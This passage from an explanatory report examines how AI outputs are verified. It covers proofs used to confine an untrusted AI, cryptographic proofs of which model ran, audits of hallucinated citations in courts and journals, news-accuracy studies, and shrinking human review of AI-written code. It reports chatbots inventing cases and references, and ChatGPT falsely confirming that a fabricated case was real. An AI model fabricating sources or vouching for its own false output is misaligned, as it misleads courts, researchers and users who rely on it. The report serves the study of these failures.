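Many people who work on formal methods for AI security accept much of this. They recognise that a proof can show that a program meets its specification but can't show that the specification matches the world, so they treat proof as one of several layers of protection. An attacker who can't find a fault in verified code may still measure the power consumption of the computer running it or trick an employee, and other defences have to deal with those attacks.

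This is a more modest aim than guaranteed safety, and the audits support it. A system for confining an untrusted AI depends on ordinary software, such as the program that separates one customer's virtual computer from another's. AWS has about 260,000 lines of machine-checked proofs for such a program, according to Buliani and colleagues. If the proved parts of this software really have almost no faults, an intruder has fewer ways in, whether or not anyone can model the rest of the world.

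The same approach might let people use an AI system that nobody understands. People write a specification, and the AI may act only by handing over a program with a proof that the program meets it. Nobody then has to prove anything about the AI itself, which would be very hard. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved how accurate some tiny networks similar to language models were at picking the largest of several numbers. Even these proofs took a lot of computation, and the amount grows so quickly with network size that the method looks hopeless for a large model.

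### Proofs of which model ran

Dickson also objected that if a company publishes a proof about its chatbot, a customer who reaches the chatbot over the internet has no way to tell whether the system that replies is the one the proof covers.

Cryptography can help with part of this. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that ties the company to one set of model weights (the numbers that determine what the model does) without revealing them. With each answer it sends a *proof of inference*, which shows that running the committed model on the given input produces that output. The customer can check the proof without having the weights or the computing power to run the model.

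Such proofs build on the interactive proofs for logical formulas, in which a verifier checks a huge sum by asking a few random questions. A language model mostly multiplies matrices, and each entry of a matrix product is also a sum. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic supplies the random questions, so the customer doesn't have to take part. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could produce a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is still far too slow for a chatbot that normally replies in seconds, but it might be acceptable for an occasional audit.

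A proof of inference would expose a company that charges for a large model but secretly runs a cheaper one. It would also let a regulator confirm that the model in use is the one that passed its safety tests. But the proof must also cover any hidden instructions the company adds to the customer's question. And if the model picks its words at random, the company could run it many times and send the answer it likes best, unless the proof also fixes the random numbers.

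None of this shows whether the answer is true. A model that invents a meaning for PGGB did compute that meaning, and the proof for it is as valid as the proof for a correct reply. In the odds formula, *a* equals *f*, so a valid proof doesn't change the odds that the answer is correct. The proof can still make other evidence usable. If independent testers have found that a certain model gets 95% of tax questions right, that figure is relevant to a customer with a similar question only if the same model wrote the reply, which the proof can show.

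## How AI answers are checked in everyday use: audits and surveys

In the experiments with human judges, researchers gave people an answer and asked whether it was right. In everyday use, nobody asks people that question, and someone may paste a chatbot's answer into a court filing without ever wondering whether it is correct. Auditors study everyday use by collecting answers and documents already in circulation and counting the errors in them.

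Most of these audits look at citations, because anyone can usually find out in a few minutes whether a cited court case or paper exists.

### Court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes cases in which a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material an AI system made up. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. In one case listed for October 2025, a person suing United Airlines without a lawyer copied much of the filings from an AI program. Five of the cited cases were fabricated, and the court issued a warning.

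At the end of 2025 the database contained 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the company Vaquill.

The count tripled in less than ten months, but it can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contain citations from a chatbot or how many fake ones the courts missed. The count would also grow if judges looked harder or more people sent cases to Charlotin, even if lawyers were no more careless than before. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that look up sources before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. But that rate is for the tools' answers,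 and a lawyer who checks them can remove the errors before filing.

Looking up a case takes minutes, so a fabricated case in a filing almost always means that nobody looked it up. Some people do check, but in a way that can't reveal the fabrication. In 2023, for example, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real, and it said yes.

### References in scientific papers

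Several teams have audited the reference lists of papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers papers from three conferences on language technology. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses GPTZero's scan of papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero sells the tool it used for the scan. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a biomedical audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers four large collections of papers from several fields.

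| Source | Sample | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 | No such work exists, or at least two details, such as authors and venue, match no reliable source | 0.28% of papers in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 | The tool couldn't find the source, and GPTZero's staff judged it a probable fabrication | 1.1% of papers |
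| Retraction Watch, on Topaz's audit | Nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers | The cited paper doesn't exist | One paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, one in 277 in early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in 2.5 million papers | Titles that no database could match, beyond the share that went unmatched before chatbots | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025, depending on the collection |

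The two biomedical estimates of fake references per paper differ by a factor of more than forty. Zhao and colleagues put the share of non-existent references in biomedical journal papers at 0.27% in August 2025. Papers in their sample have about 51 references each, so this would mean one fake reference for every seven papers. Topaz's team found a fake in only one paper in 458 that year. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the team found 4,046 fakes in 2,810 papers in total, or about 1.4 per affected paper.

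Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between the two estimates. Topaz's team used AI to separate real fabrications from badly formatted references, and may have missed many fabrications. Zhao's team didn't classify individual references. It attributed the whole increase in unmatched titles to language models, so its estimate would be too high if databases had also become slower to list new papers. Both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024, so there is much better evidence for the rise than for how common fabricated references are.

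Fake references still get past reviewers. Three to five reviewers had read each NeurIPS paper. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. Carelessness is only part of the reason. The median paper in Sakai and colleagues' sample has 39 references, so a reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 78 minutes. Authors have less of an excuse, because they are supposed to have read the works they cite.

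Some fake references may stand in for real papers. According to Fortune (2026), NeurIPS suggested that authors may have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it for a formatted reference. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a similar case when Google Scholar notified him of a citation to his work in a dental journal. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that he didn't recognise the reference, although its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

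### News answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries test ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*, professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

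In the study, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. This figure includes answers with missing or misleading attributions, so it is not the share of false answers. Of all answers, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

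The broadcasters had a stake in the result, since they compete with the assistants for readers. But journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misreports their own organisation's work.

This was the second round of the research, following a smaller study the BBC published in February 2025. beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* quotes the broadcasters as seeing some improvement between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but no third round seems to have appeared by the autumn of 2026. The companies have replaced their models several times since the second round, so its percentages may no longer apply.

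### Existence, support and truth

Checking a citation takes more than confirming that the source exists, because a real source may not support the claim. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a framework called CiteTracer that separates existence (whether the source exists) from attribution (whether it supports the claim). Someone who wants to rely on the claim also has to check whether the source is right.

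Suppose a chatbot writes that people overestimate the correctness of AI answers by up to 80.8 percentage points, and cites a 2025 paper by Huemmer and others.

1. **Does the source exist?** A search for the title finds Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*. This takes a minute or two.
2. **Does it support the claim?** The abstract does give a gap of up to 80.8 points. But the figure comes from one of four problems, and the participants were 23 people recruited from one German campus. The chatbot reported the number correctly and was wrong to apply it to people in general.
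3. **Is the source right?** In the problem behind the figure, participants had to work out how much of two products a company should make to earn the most. Of those who asked ChatGPT, 93.8% thought the answer was correct. The researchers subtracted 13.0%, which they give as the share of correct answers. But another table in the same paper counts 11 correct answers out of 23, or 47.8%, which would make the gap 46 points. Even that figure is doubtful, because it compares the beliefs of those who used ChatGPT with the results of everyone who tried the problem.

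An audit that checked only whether cited works exist would have passed this citation. The audits of scientific papers mostly checked only that, so they are of little use for estimating how often papers cite real works for things those works don't contain. Charlotin's database, as Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford describes it, also includes false quotations from real cases and misrepresentations of them, which are failures of support. It also includes citations of real cases that a later court has overturned, since a lawyer may quote such a case accurately and still be wrong about the law.

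The Huemmer paper is part of a longitudinal pilot study. In the third wave, the researchers also asked participants whether they could check AI answers themselves. For simple problems, 86% said they could, compared with 68% for difficult problems and 59% for complex ones. Participants then tried two problems the researchers classed as complex, and 67% solved one and 48% solved the other. It seems plausible that people find checking harder as problems get harder, but the sample is too small to show by how much, and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

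They also report that people believed ChatGPT's answers more often than they said they could prove them. On a probability problem, 88.2% of those who used ChatGPT thought its answer was correct, and 71.4% said they could prove it. In a group this small, 88.2% can only be 15 people out of 17, while 71.4% fits 15 out of 21, so the gap may come from differences in who answered each question.

### What people say they do and what the records show

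The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, in which 4% of respondents across 27 countries or regions said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. But *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

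The two figures conflict less than they seem to. "Always or often" is stricter than clicking through at all. The 4% is also a share of all respondents, and only about 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news in a given week. If most of those who click are weekly users, they could be a large share of that 10%. Neither figure measures how often people check an answer, since someone may click a link to read more, or check a claim without clicking.

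Another weakness of asking people about their checking is that they may mean different things by "checking". In Huemmer and colleagues' pilot, 70% said they used AI for checking correctness. Some of them may have been checking one AI answer with another.

Programmers leave better evidence, because the websites where they share code record who reviewed each change. A programmer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before anyone merges it into the main code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source pull requests that people had written with AI and found that 79% of the merged ones had received no review or comment from anyone except the author.

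*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The share of pull requests reviewed by another person was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all pull requests, including those with no sign of AI use.

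These records show how often a second person left evidence of reviewing the code, so they can miss checks. A programmer may have read and tested the code carefully before submitting it, and a small project may have nobody else to review it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

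| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while its reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs. By these figures, people still commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that got no written human comment roughly quadrupled.

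Reviewers had more to read overall, but they don't seem to have been easier on AI code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or declined a little. A manager could take this as proof that the missing reviews had been unnecessary.

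It isn't, because a revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change. Roughly,

**revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faulty changes that someone notices and undoes.**

Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and developers undo half of those, so the revert rate is 2%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but developers undo only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%. Developers at this company could well have been undoing a smaller share of faulty changes, since they were reading less of the code. A stable merge rate is even weaker evidence, because reviewers who approve without comment will keep it high however bad the code is.

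Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert. By April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown to about 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes were for old bugs or for new AI code. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next one or two weeks. But security holes and badly organised code can take much longer to cause problems, and output had only just doubled when the study ended.

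The researchers claim only that quality did not suddenly collapse, which seems right. Their data would also be compatible with no decline, or with a slow one that nobody noticed. To find out which, the company could have engineers thoroughly review a few hundred randomly chosen merged changes from before and after the target, without knowing which period each came from.

### When a check is worth its cost

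Nobody can check everything, and it would be a waste of time to try. A simple rule is that a check is worth doing if

**probability of an error × share of errors the check catches × loss avoided > cost of the check.**

The share of errors the check catches is 1 − *f*, where *f* is the false acceptance rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the citations a chatbot gives a lawyer are fake, looking one up catches 95% of the fakes, and a fake that reaches the court costs the lawyer $5,000. The expected benefit of looking up a citation is 0.01 × 0.95 × $5,000, or $47.50. If the lookup takes two minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, it costs $10. It would break even if only one citation in 475 were fake. Asking the chatbot whether its own citation is real costs almost nothing, but if the answer is nearly always yes, the benefit is close to zero.

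Suppose someone asks an assistant about a foreign election out of curiosity. By the broadcasters' figure, the answer has a 20% chance of a major accuracy problem. If reading the source would reveal 80% of such problems and being misinformed does 50 cents' worth of harm, the expected benefit of reading it is 8 cents. Few people would spend three minutes on that, so readers who rarely click through aren't necessarily foolish. The same readers should check an answer about the dose of a medicine, because an error there could do much more harm.

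Some of the time spent on checking goes to false alarms. Sakai and colleagues' program flagged 2,950 papers, but when they checked by hand, only 295 contained a fake reference. Among papers with at least four flagged references, 77% contained a fake one. A conference with little time could check those first, but if it stopped there, it would miss most of the affected papers, which usually had only one or two flagged references.

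The rule also suggests an order for checking a citation. Checking that the source exists takes minutes, so it is nearly always worth doing. Finding out whether the source supports the claim can take an hour of reading. Finding out whether the source is right may take far longer, and for Baker's theorem it took half a century. In code review, He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can be accepted without human review, so that reviewers have time for the others.

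People also skip checks that are clearly worth doing, and one reason may be that they count only their own expected loss when a wrong answer also harms others. In *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the New York judge Linda Kevins points out that fake citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court.

Penalties can change this calculation. The organisers of ACL 2026, one of the main conferences on language technology, ran a final check on the papers they had accepted and found more than 100 that cited non-existent works. A program flagged the references and people confirmed each one. The organisers then rejected the papers, though some authors may already have booked their travel.
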